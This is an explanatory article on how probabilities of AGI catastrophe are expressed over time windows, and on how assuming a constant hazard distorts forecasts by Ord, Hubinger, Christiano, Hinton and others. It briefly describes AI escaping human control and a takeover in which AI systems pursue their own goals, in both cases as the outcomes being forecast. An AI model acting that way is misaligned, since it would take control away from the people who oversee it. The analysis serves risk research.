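# When an AGI catastrophe might occur: rolling-window estimates and the assumption of constant risk per century

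## How the risk of a catastrophe over time is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers fear that building one could lead to disaster, either because the system escapes human control or because people use it to do enormous harm. Forecasters usually express this risk as a probability over a period of time, such as ten percent per century. Calculating the risk for this decade, the century after this one, or the next thousand years from that figure requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time.

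A risk stated "per century" literally means a steady rate, which would give the risk for the next ten years, the next hundred, and the century after that. But such figures are often only estimates of the total risk over the next hundred years. Almost all of that risk could fall either within the next ten years or after them, and the estimate doesn't cover the following century.

### Which event

Most forecasting panels ask about a *global catastrophe*, an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's people. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions of AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. By its definition, the deaths must come within five years and exceed 10 percent of the population at the outset.

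The estimated risk depends heavily on which event is being forecast. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The experts' figure for a global catastrophe from AI by 2050 was 2 percent, about a thirtieth as high, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

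An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, including a permanent loss of control to AI. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) follows similar wording by Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described two ways humanity could lose its potential without dying out: a collapse that leaves the survivors as foragers forever, and a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity may not be existential, since the survivors may rebuild, and an existential catastrophe may kill fewer people than that.

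In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves rejects the simpler definition of catastrophe that counts only extinction, partly because humanity will inevitably go extinct at some point. Over a long enough period, the probability of extinction is 100 percent, whatever anyone does about AI.

Some studies define catastrophe more narrowly than Ord does. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven skeptics. The main question was whether AI would cause extinction or "unrecoverable collapse" by 2100. According to a forum comment by Jhrosenberg, collapse meant that world output fell below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or population fell below one million, for at least a million years, beginning before 2100. A populous, productive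 dictatorship under AI control would not count. The concerned group's median forecast was 20 percent and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. Both groups also forecast a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, major falls in population and very low self-reported well-being. The concerned group's median for these was 40 percent and the skeptics' was 30 percent. The medians differed by a factor of more than 160 on the first question but only about 1.3 on the second, because the second covered more outcomes and a longer period.

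### Which period

Forecast periods come in three kinds. A *fixed deadline* ends on a set date, as in the concerned group's estimate of a 20 percent risk by 2100. A *rolling window*, or sliding window, has a fixed length and starts on the date of the forecast. Ord's well-known estimate of a one in ten risk from unaligned AI, for example, covers the next hundred years.

An *event-anchored window* starts when a specified event occurs, whatever the date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The window runs from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group expects to take a year and a half at full speed. Converting this figure into a risk by a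 calendar date requires a second forecast, of when the window will end. If the window has a 40 percent chance of ending by 2035, and development runs at full speed in that case, the risk by 2035 is at least 0.4 × 0.75, or 30 percent.

When a time window starts at an event such as the arrival of AGI, that event needs to be defined as carefully as the catastrophe. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, cites a survey whose criterion was a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI that outperforms humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. AI could meet the second definition years after the first, and "within ten years of AGI" would then refer to a different ten-year period under each.

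Writers can easily confuse a fixed deadline with a rolling window. For instance, McAleese gives Ord's figure as about 10 percent in the 21st century, but when Ord's book was published in 2020, the end of the century was about eighty years away, not a hundred.

The gap between the two kinds of period widens as the deadline nears. Take a steady risk of ten percent per century, and a forecaster who answers the same two questions at different dates:

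| Date of the forecast (start of year) | Risk before 2100 | Risk in the next hundred years |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 7.1% | 10% |
| 2050 | 5.1% | 10% |
| 2080 | 2.1% | 10% |
| 2090 | 1.05% | 10% |
| 2099 | 0.105% | 10% |

The world is no safer in the last row than in the first. The period before a fixed deadline gets a year shorter with each year that passes, while a rolling window stays the same length because a new year is added at the end.

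The figures in the middle column would also fall if the risk were uneven, provided the years gone by carried some risk and the forecaster has learned nothing new. So someone who gives the same "by 2100" figure in 2026 as in 2022 has become more pessimistic about the years that remain, unless they thought the four years in between carried no risk.

### From a hazard rate to a probability

The table's calculations start from the *hazard rate*, h(t), which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens at time t, given that it has not happened already. The rate has this condition because an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so the risk in 2090 applies only to futures in which it has not happened before then.

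Adding up the hazard rate from the present to time t gives the *cumulative hazard*, H(t). The *survival probability*, the chance of reaching t without a catastrophe, is then

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

and the chance of a catastrophe by t is 1 − e^(−H(t)). The exponential comes from multiplying. Cut the period into very short steps. The chance of getting through one step is 1 minus the hazard rate times the length of the step, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of those numbers. As the steps shrink, the product approaches e^(−H(t)).

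Gan gives an example with a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent, slightly less than the 12 percent found by adding the monthly hazards. The cumulative hazard and the probability differ much more when the risk is larger. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386, since a cumulative hazard can exceed 1.

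For a window of length w that opens at time t, the probability is

1 − S(t+w)/S(t)

S(t) − S(t+w) is the chance, as seen from today, that the catastrophe happens in the window that opens at time t and lasts for w. Dividing by S(t), the chance that it hasn't happened by time t, gives the risk for people who reach the window. If the risk is a steady 10 percent per century, people who reach the second century face a 10 percent risk in it. Seen from today, the chance that the catastrophe happens in the second century is 9 percent, because there is a 10 percent chance that it happens in the first.

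Now the opening question has an answer, at least for the steady case. Ten percent per century means e^(−100h) = 0.9, so h is −ln(0.9)/100, or about 0.00105 a year. That gives:

- 0.105 percent in a year;
- 1.05 percent in a decade;
- 10 percent in a century;
- 65 percent in a thousand years.

If the risk of a catastrophe is a constant 10 percent per century, the chance of one occurring within ten centuries is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Multiplying 10 percent by ten would wrongly give 100 percent. The chance passes one half after about 660 years.

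The same formulas can test whether a set of forecasts fits a steady hazard. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group gave a median probability of 20 percent for a catastrophe between 2023 and 2100. If that hazard stayed constant, the probability of a catastrophe within a thousand years would be about 94 percent. The group's median for the thousand years was 40 percent, even though that forecast covered a broader set of outcomes. Because these are medians, no single participant need hold both numbers, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it. The concerned participants must expect the hazard to fall steeply after this century.

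The skeptics' answers are harder to interpret. At a constant hazard, their 30 percent over a thousand years would imply about 2.7 percent before 2100, but they gave 0.12 percent for extinction or collapse by then. Nearly all of their 30 percent may be for the milder outcomes, or they may expect the hazard to rise. A rising hazard would fit their median date of 2450 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, compared with the concerned group's 2045.

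### A constant hazard has no memory

When the hazard rate h is constant, H(t) equals h times t, and the ratio S(t+w)/S(t) reduces to e^(−hw), which does not depend on the starting time t. A civilization that has survived nine centuries at a risk of 10 percent per century therefore faces the same risk over the next century as one that has just begun. This is why every entry in the right-hand column of the table is 10 percent, as it would be for the year 3000.

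A single rolling forecast of ten percent over the next hundred years is compatible with any pattern of risk that adds up to ten percent over that period, so it doesn't show that the hazard is constant. Evidence of that would have to come from forecasts for other windows, with different lengths or later starting dates.

Nobody knows the hazard rate, so the forecast risk per century can fall over time even if the true risk is constant. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the true risk is 20 percent per century and that it is zero. The forecast for the first century is 10 percent. If that century passes without a catastrophe, the probability of the 20 percent hypothesis falls from 50 percent to about 44 percent, and the forecast for the next century falls to 8.9 percent. The initial forecast for the first thousand years is 45 percent, compared with 65 percent if the risk were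 known to be 10 percent per century.

### State risk and step risk

Whether it makes sense to quote a risk per century depends on the kind of risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with distinguishing state risks from step risks. A *state risk* grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. A *step risk* comes from making a transition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

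Medicine involves both state risks and step risks. A patient with an untreated aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery, faces a state risk because the artery may rupture in any year, and waiting ten years is riskier than waiting one. Surgery to repair the artery carries a step risk. The patient may die of the operation but does not face that risk again each year afterwards, so it would not make sense to express it as a risk per century.

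Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk to humanity. If no one deflects them, the chance that a large one hits the Earth by 2030 is slightly higher than the chance that one hits by 2029. McAleese, drawing on Ord, puts the total existential risk from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Measuring this risk per century makes sense because it accumulates roughly evenly over time.

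AI is "perhaps the clearest example" of a step risk, according to the EA Forum page. McAleese argues the same for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds. The risk would rise sharply around the time superintelligence was created and then stop growing, either because the catastrophe had happened or because a well-aligned superintelligence could prevent all later ones. On this view, the risk depends on how well people have prepared by the time they build it. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) would lower that chance by about one percentage point.

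A step risk can still yield a figure for the coming century. Suppose the transition to AGI has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and a 50 percent chance of happening in the next hundred years. The risk over those hundred years is then 10 percent, the same as in the steady case. But over a thousand years it cannot exceed 20 percent, while the steady hazard gives 65 percent. Once the transition is safely over, the rolling-window estimate falls to zero. The 10 percent is the chance that the transition happens this century multiplied by the chance that it ends in catastrophe. Treating it as a rate and applying it to later centuries would count the same one-time risk repeatedly.

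AGI may not be a pure step risk. The invention of nuclear weapons was also a transition, and the danger it created has lasted ever since. McAleese's argument depends on a superintelligence that is both safe and powerful enough to remove every other threat. A world with many advanced systems, any of which might go wrong in any year, would carry a state risk for as long as it ran them. Gan includes both kinds of risk in one model. State hazard accumulates for each month that an AI model of a given capability exists, and step hazard accumulates for each unit of capability gained. Slowing development therefore adds months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. A pause stops step hazard from accumulating while it lasts, but existing AI models continue to add state hazard.

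## Ten percent in a century and ten percent in a decade

Toby Ord's one in ten is his personal estimate, in *The Precipice*, of the chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. In the same table, he put engineered pandemics at about one in thirty, nuclear war and climate change at about one in a thousand each, and all the threats together at about one in six. Unaligned AI makes up more than half of that total.

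In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than ten percent, close to the figure Ord gave for a century. If the risk is constant over time, Hubinger's estimate implies that AI is at least ten times as dangerous per year as Ord thought, but the two may hardly disagree if the risk varies.

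### What Ord's figure includes

Ord asked readers to take his numbers as orders of magnitude, and said that each could easily be three times higher or lower. For AI, that means about 3 to 30 percent. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found even a factor of three surprisingly precise for such a topic. A commenter on Aird's post suggested that it came from rounding, since Ord seems to have rounded many of his estimates to the nearest power of ten, which can put a number off by a factor of about 3.16, the square root of ten.

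Aird also couldn't tell what Ord meant by "unaligned". The word might cover only AI systems that don't try to do what their operators want. It might also cover systems that try but make a catastrophic mistake, systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator, or systems that upset the balance between nuclear powers without having any goals of their own. Ord concentrated on an AI system seizing control of the future, which he found the most plausible route to disaster. He mentioned a slow handover of power and deliberate misuse as other threats, but didn't make clear whether the one in ten includes them. The definition affects the timing of the risk as well as its size. A seizure of power would probably come soon after AI became capable of it, while a slow handover could take decades, and misuse could happen in any year when powerful AI is available.

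If Ord treats AI as a step risk, his 10 percent could combine a 50 percent chance of AGI within the hundred years with a 20 percent chance of failure, or near-certain AGI with a 10 percent chance of failure. A forecaster who started with the first pair and then became sure that AGI was coming this century would have to double the estimate to 20 percent, while one who was already sure would keep it at 10 percent.

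In a later lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. On AI, he pointed to much greater public awareness of the dangers. He counted this as about five years of change, because he had finished the text of *The Precipice* well before it was published. Ord expects risks to change within five years, so he is not treating his figures as fixed rates per century.

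### How a constant rate gets in

Aird (2020) also built a public database of existential risk estimates. They came in awkwardly different forms. Ord gave a total for a hundred years, the philosopher John Leslie gave one for five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave odds for the end of this century. To make the estimates of total risk comparable, the spreadsheet converts each into a risk per year and a risk per century:

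| Forecaster | Original estimate | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | 30% or more over five centuries | 0.07% | 6.89% |
| Rees, 2003 | 50% by the end of the century | 0.71% | 51.06% |
| Ord, 2020 | about 17% over a hundred years | 0.19% | 17% |

This is a sensible way to make the estimates comparable, but it assumes constant risk per century, a view the forecasters may not share. Leslie gave odds for five hundred years as a whole, so the 6.89 percent describes his view of the next century only if he thought all five centuries equally dangerous. A few forecasters in the database stated an annual rate themselves, so for them the assumption is needed only to convert that rate into a risk per century.

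The spreadsheet leaves these columns empty for AI, but they can be calculated the same way. Ord's ten percent in a century becomes about 0.105 percent a year. Hubinger's ten percent in a decade becomes about 1.05 percent a year, or 65 percent in a century, which is far above the top of Ord's range.

Most of this disagreement comes from the conversion. Someone who believes that AI has a ten percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the next ten years, and that the danger will be over if it doesn't, would answer "ten percent" for both the next decade and the next century. The two headline figures are therefore compatible, and they are not enough to tell whether Ord and Hubinger disagree.

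Hubinger's event is also narrower than Ord's, since it counts only the death of every human. Hubinger's figure for an existential catastrophe should therefore be at least as high as his figure for extinction, and possibly much higher.

### Whether Ord or Hubinger could accept it

Ord could not assume a constant risk per century, at least beyond this century. Aird lists, alongside the one in six, Ord's estimate that humanity has about a one in two chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe, over all of time, and eventually achieving something close to the best future open to it. At a constant one in six per century, the chance of survival would fall below one half after about 380 years and keep falling towards zero. At a constant ten percent per century, the risk from AI alone would bring it below one half after about 660 years.

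Ord's two figures also limit the risk after this century. If humanity has a five in six chance of getting through the next hundred years and at least a one in two chance of getting through those and all later centuries, then the combined risk in the later centuries, if humanity reaches them, is at most 40 percent. So Ord must expect the danger to fall substantially at some point. His figures don't specify how the ten percent risk from AI is spread within the hundred years.

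Hubinger gave his figure in a reply to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and posted a long public warning. Coxon's post had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger agreed with Coxon and, according to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He also said that "the risk from present models is low", the British radio station Gaydio reported. He worried that AI would build smarter versions of itself, and that this was happening faster than expected.

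That is hard to reconcile with a constant rate, because it describes a hazard that is low in September 2026 and rises if and when AI systems become superintelligent. The average over the decade may be 1.05 percent a year, but he would presumably assign a lower annual rate to the first few months and a higher one to some later year.

It is harder to infer what Hubinger expects after 2036. The 65 percent figure assumes nine more decades, each as dangerous as the first. If he sees superintelligence as a pure step risk, he would expect little danger after a safe transition. He could expect the risk to continue if he thought the transition might not come until the 2040s, or that every new generation of superintelligence would bring the same danger again. His remarks fit any of these views, so they don't justify attributing the 65 percent estimate to him.

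### From "the next decade" to "by 2030"

A week after Hubinger's post, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but a few lines later restated his words as a greater than 10 percent chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030. A decade from September 2026 ends in September 2036. The mistake is easy to make, particularly because Coxon's post had used the phrase "by the end of the decade".

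At a constant rate, ten percent in a decade gives about 4.4 percent by the end of 2030, roughly 4.3 years after the post. If "by 2030" means before the year begins, the figure is about 3.4 percent. A forecaster who believed in ten percent by the end of 2030 and in a constant rate would have to give about 22 percent for the full decade, so restating ten percent in a decade as ten percent by 2030 more than doubles the risk.

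The 4.4 percent figure is only one possible correction. "Ten percent by 2030" would be close to Hubinger's view if he thought nearly all the danger would come before 2031, but far too high if he expected superintelligence in the 2030s. A writer who shortens a forecast period without mentioning how the risk is spread over it has usually made an assumption about that spread by accident.

Shendruk's main complaint is that such numbers are hunches, with no data or agreed method behind them. This is largely fair, and some forecasters say the same about their own figures. But a hunch about ten years is still different from a hunch about four. Shendruk's table lists well-known people's "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability of an AI disaster, but not the period each estimate covers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is listed at 10–25 percent, and readers can't tell from that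 how likely he thinks a disaster is before 2030 or before 2100.

### Christiano and Hinton

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and are in control, and anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military. He thinks a takeover might kill many people but would not have to. It would meet Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, and Hubinger's definition of extinction only if it killed everyone.

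Christiano put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, and hoped it was lower because governments might step in. A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than ten percent if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano spoke as a private citizen.

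The ten percent for one year and the coin flip for three aren't directly comparable, because the ten percent allows for the chance that developers slow down and the coin flip assumes that they don't. Comparing them anyway would suggest that the hazard more than doubles, from ten percent in the first year to about 25 percent in each of the next two. The coin flip should instead be compared with "significantly more than" ten percent. A constant hazard that reaches one half in three years is about 21 percent a year, which fits that description. Christiano also said that much of the three-year risk lay further out than the next six to twelve months. Under a constant hazard, about three fifths of the risk would fall after the first year, so this statement fits either a constant or a rising hazard, and his statements don't settle which he has in mind.

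Commentators can leave out an estimate's condition or period, as Shendruk left out six years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, opens with a 50 percent chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can. This keeps the condition but omits the three-year period.

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, has given several figures over the years. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as calling a ten percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years "a reasonable number". It also quotes him from April 2024 as thinking that the existential threat was more than 50 percent, with no period given. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he gave 10 to 20 percent on CNN in August 2026, again without a period. In the same interview, Hinton called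 all such estimates wild guesses.

That makes four people who have at some point said roughly ten percent, about four different periods:

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Per year, at a constant rate | Per century, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 0.105% | 10% |
| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | 0.53% | 41% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 10 years | 1.05% | 65% |
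| Christiano | AI takeover | 1 year | 10% | 99.997% |

The last column is absurd as an account of what these people believe. Christiano's earlier numbers make this especially clear in his case.

### Whether the periods moved with the calendar

In 2019 Christiano estimated that failure to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about ten percent. Aird records that he called this "kind of a random number" and said he would give different ones if asked again. By 2023, according to *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model*, he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent. He also gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That total combined the 22 percent for takeover, 9 percent for extinction by other routes, such as a more destructive war, and 15 percent for other permanent mistakes,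 such as a lasting dystopia.

Christiano's 46 percent applies to a window measured from an event, not from a calendar date. In 2026 he switched to periods of one and three years, starting from the time of the forecast. His probability of takeover also rose, from 22 percent at any time to about even odds within three years if nobody slows down. Simply sliding the same estimate forward would have left both the period and the number unchanged.

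Constantin reports that Christiano explained the change by pointing to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is close to the one he might have described in 2016. His probability of takeover given superintelligence may have changed much less than his estimate of when superintelligence will arrive. He told Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

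We can't test Hinton's estimates the same way, because those from 2024 and 2026 have no period to compare with the 20 years. But Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed. That alone would move some of the risk into earlier years, so his estimate for the next decade could rise even if his total stayed at 10 to 20 percent.

### What repeating an estimate commits a forecaster to

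Suppose that in September 2027 Hubinger again estimates a ten percent risk within the next decade. The new forecast drops the year that has just passed and adds the year from September 2036 to September 2037. Both forecasts cover the nine years in between.

If a forecaster expects to give the same answer next year, the risk in the eleventh year must equal the risk in the first, given survival until then. Expecting to give the same answer every year forever commits the forecaster to much more. The risk can vary within a decade, but the pattern must repeat every ten years, so each decade has the same total risk and the risk per century is again 65 percent. Someone who plans to say "ten percent in the next decade" every year has therefore accepted the extrapolation, knowingly or not.

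A forecaster who thinks the danger is temporary should expect the estimate for the next decade to fall as safe years pass. Suppose a ten percent risk is spread evenly over the ten years to September 2036 and is zero after that. The estimate would be 9 percent after one safe year and about 5 percent after five. To still say ten percent after five years, the forecaster would have to expect some risk after 2036 or roughly double the risk in the years that remain.

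Either change could be reasonable. If AGI turned out to be further off than people thought, the same danger would still lie ahead, so a forecaster could keep the same estimate without believing in a constant rate. But if this happens year after year, so that AGI always seems about ten years away, the forecaster should start to expect the delay and put less risk on the near years.

The shorter the period, the sooner it matters that the window moves. If Ord repeated his estimate in 2026, his century would lose six years and gain six in the 2120s, which could hardly make a visible difference. A six-year shift would replace more than half of Hubinger's decade. Christiano's three-year period will contain entirely new years by November 2029, and if he gives the same odds then, people will reasonably ask what went differently from what he expected.

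### Why such estimates are hard to score

Nobody will be able to check Ord's estimate until 2120, or even Hubinger's until 2036. If either restates his figure with a new starting date, the public will remember the new date and may never check the old forecast.

The harder problem is that nobody would survive extinction to score the forecasts. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, so lower scores are better. If the decade ends safely, a forecast of ten percent scores 0.01, a forecast of one percent scores 0.0001, and a forecast of zero gets a perfect score of 0. Whenever anyone is alive to score extinction forecasts, the lower ones score better, whether or not they were closer to the true risk.

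Surviving a decade without a catastrophe is only weak evidence against a risk of ten percent per decade. Someone who thought the true risk was equally likely to be ten percent or one percent per decade would, after a safe decade, still give about 48 percent to the higher rate. Survival would be much stronger evidence against Christiano's estimate of 50 percent over three years. Someone who thought that estimate and a risk of one percent over three years were equally likely to be right would, after three safe years, give his estimate about 34 percent. But his estimate assumes that development continues as fast as possible. If governments or companies slow it down, survival will be very weak evidence against his estimate.

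Repeating the forecast every year doesn't add much data either. If Hubinger gave his estimate each September, eleven of his forecasts would have ended by September 2046, but only two of them could cover decades that don't overlap.

The commenter on Aird's post proposed testing a forecaster's record on other events and hoping that it carries over, which is at least feasible. A related approach is to score forecasts of the steps that the disaster depends on. For instance, Christiano's one-in-three estimate for superintelligence within a year can be checked in November 2027, provided that development hasn't slowed and people can agree on what counts as superintelligence.

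### Giving the ten percent year

In *AI Risk timelines* (January 2026), an update of a 2022 post, Greg Colbourn argues that writers on AGI should lead with the year by which it has a ten percent chance of arriving, rather than the 50 percent year they usually quote. He says they should treat the ten percent year as the deadline for preventing a catastrophe, and that waiting for the median date is reckless when everyone's lives are at stake. Following an analogy of Stuart Russell's, he asks what people would do if there were a ten percent chance of aliens landing this year. On his reading of published forecasts, the ten percent year for AGI was 2026.

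Colbourn's ten percent is a chance of AGI, which a reader could easily mistake for a chance of catastrophe. He thinks the first would soon lead to the second, because AGI would automate AI research and quickly lead to superintelligence that nobody can control. Commenters disputed this. One, fergusq, pointed out that a forecast Colbourn relied on defines AGI by a handful of tests, including school mathematics questions and an old video game, and that a system could pass them without being dangerous. Colbourn replied that a single system able to pass them all would be general enough to do much else, including AI research. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, put both the chance of AGI in 2026 and the chance of doom given AGI at no more than ten percent. Together, those estimates give at most a one percent chance of catastrophe from AGI built in 2026.

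The format would work better for the catastrophe itself. The ten percent year is 2120 on Ord's estimate, 2036 at the latest on Hubinger's, and about 2027 on Christiano's. These dates don't require assuming a constant rate, because each forecaster gave both the probability and the period. They also stay fixed unless the forecaster changes his mind. Reaching the date without a catastrophe would not refute him, because he gave that outcome a 90 percent chance.

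## Estimates from the historical frequency of disasters

Forecasters often start from a *reference class*, a set of past events similar to the one they are forecasting. An insurer, for instance, estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. The frequency of the event within the class is its *base rate*, which forecasters then adjust for whatever makes the new case different. Nobody has records of what happens after someone builds AGI, so forecasters have to use reference classes drawn from other things, such as wars, animal extinctions or earlier inventions.

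### Counting catastrophes since 1500

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, counted human disasters in *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* (2023). He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labor, and looked for events that killed at least one percent of the world's population in less than ten years. He found eleven since 1500, a rate of about 2 percent a year.

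None of the eleven disasters came close to killing ten percent of humanity, the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. The deadliest was World War II, at 3.1 percent, according to a table in Steinhardt's draft of the post, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*. He therefore extrapolated from the sizes of the disasters. The frequency of events that kill at least a given share of humanity is roughly inversely proportional to that share, a pattern known as Zipf's law, so events that kill at least ten percent should be a tenth as common as those that kill at least one percent. That gives a probability of 0.2 percent a year, or about 5 percent over 25 years and 18 percent over a century.

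The table in the draft, which goes back to 230 BC, allows a rough check of Steinhardt's rate. It includes two events above ten percent, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death. Two events in about 2,250 years is 0.09 percent a year, roughly half that rate, though ancient records probably miss some disasters.

Steinhardt also tested whether the rate was constant, using a larger set of events that killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity. He ran two statistical tests on the decades from 1500 to 1900 and found no significant departure from a constant rate. But tests on forty decades could easily miss a gradual change, and the rate looks far from constant in the twentieth century, where he counted nine famines and five major wars in the first half and one of each in the second. He considered his analysis inconclusive on whether the rate changes over time.

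Steinhardt also raised the possibility that years are the wrong unit for measuring the rate of catastrophes. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If catastrophes came at a constant rate per doubling, they would happen much more often when growth was fast. He saw no sign of this in his data, though he wanted a more detailed analysis.

New technology did not directly cause any of the eleven disasters, which he took as a reason to lower the estimate for AI. But AI can copy itself and adapt, as a pathogen does, and large numbers of AI systems might coordinate better than any army. He expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5 percent risk over the next 25 years, so two-thirds of his total comes from his judgment about AI rather than from the historical count.

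### Surviving for 200,000 years

Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate its frequency. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead bounds the rate using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes give a constant extinction rate of μ per year, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−200,000μ).

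At a rate of one in 14,000 a year, this chance is only about one in a million, so higher rates can be ruled out with near certainty. At one in 87,000 a year, it is one in ten, which makes higher rates unlikely. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, tightens the second bound to one in 870,000 a year. Over a century, the three bounds are about 0.7, 0.11 and 0.011 percent.

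These estimates may suffer from survivorship bias, since a species that died out early could not estimate its own risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled this by adding a step that a species must reach before it can study its past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. In a very dangerous world, the few species that survived to do science would mostly have developed it quickly, so they would see a short history behind them. The bounds fail only if science almost never develops early, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found implausible.

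They also set a condition, which is that the bounds cover only risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history.

### Why the condition fails for AI

If the risk of extinction were a steady ten percent per century, the chance of humanity surviving 200,000 years would be about one in 10^91. Ord published his one-in-ten estimate for AI a year after co-writing the paper on natural extinction. Humanity's long survival is not evidence against that estimate, because AI did not exist for nearly all of that time.

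If the extinction rate has varied, the paper's method bounds only its average. The loosest bound corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 13.8 over the 200,000 years. A 50% risk of extinction in the last year would add only 0.69 to that total, so a long history of survival is almost no evidence about a danger that has just appeared. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give nuclear weapons as an example. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was more than four times their loosest annual bound.

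Starting the count when AI began doesn't solve the problem, because AI keeps becoming more capable. One standard formula for an event that has never happened in n trials gives it a chance of 1/(2 + 2n) in the next trial. Suppose each year of AI counts as a trial:

- Counting from 1982, the date of the earliest entries in a public database of AI incidents, there have been 44 safe years, and the formula gives a risk of 1.1 percent a year.
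- Counting from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, there have been four, and it gives 10 percent a year.

The longer record lowers the estimate by adding decades of systems that could not have killed everyone however badly they failed, so those years provide very little evidence about AGI. The technology changes so fast that even four years is a long time, but a shorter record would contain almost no events to count.

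### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff looked for base rates for AGI, which to his knowledge nobody had done before. He collected reference classes for human extinction and for "takeover", meaning the share of resources otherwise available to humans that superhuman AI would control. Takeover in this sense need not be a bad outcome. He placed existential risk somewhere between the two.

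He estimated the risk in the first ten years of superhuman AI, the risk in the first fifty, and the *risk per event*, which is the chance that its invention ever leads to the outcome. His averages for extinction were:

| Reference class | Ten years | Fifty years | Per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species facing a more capable newcomer | 1.64% | 6.69% | 8.91% |
| Other threats of human extinction | 0.0011% | 0.0054% | 0.12% |
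| Incidents with existing AI | 0.014% | 0.072% | 0.0001% |
| Defects in consumer products | 2.29% | 2.29% | 2.29% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 3.63% | 3.94% | not given |
| Weighted average | 1.04% | 3.75% | 4.98% |

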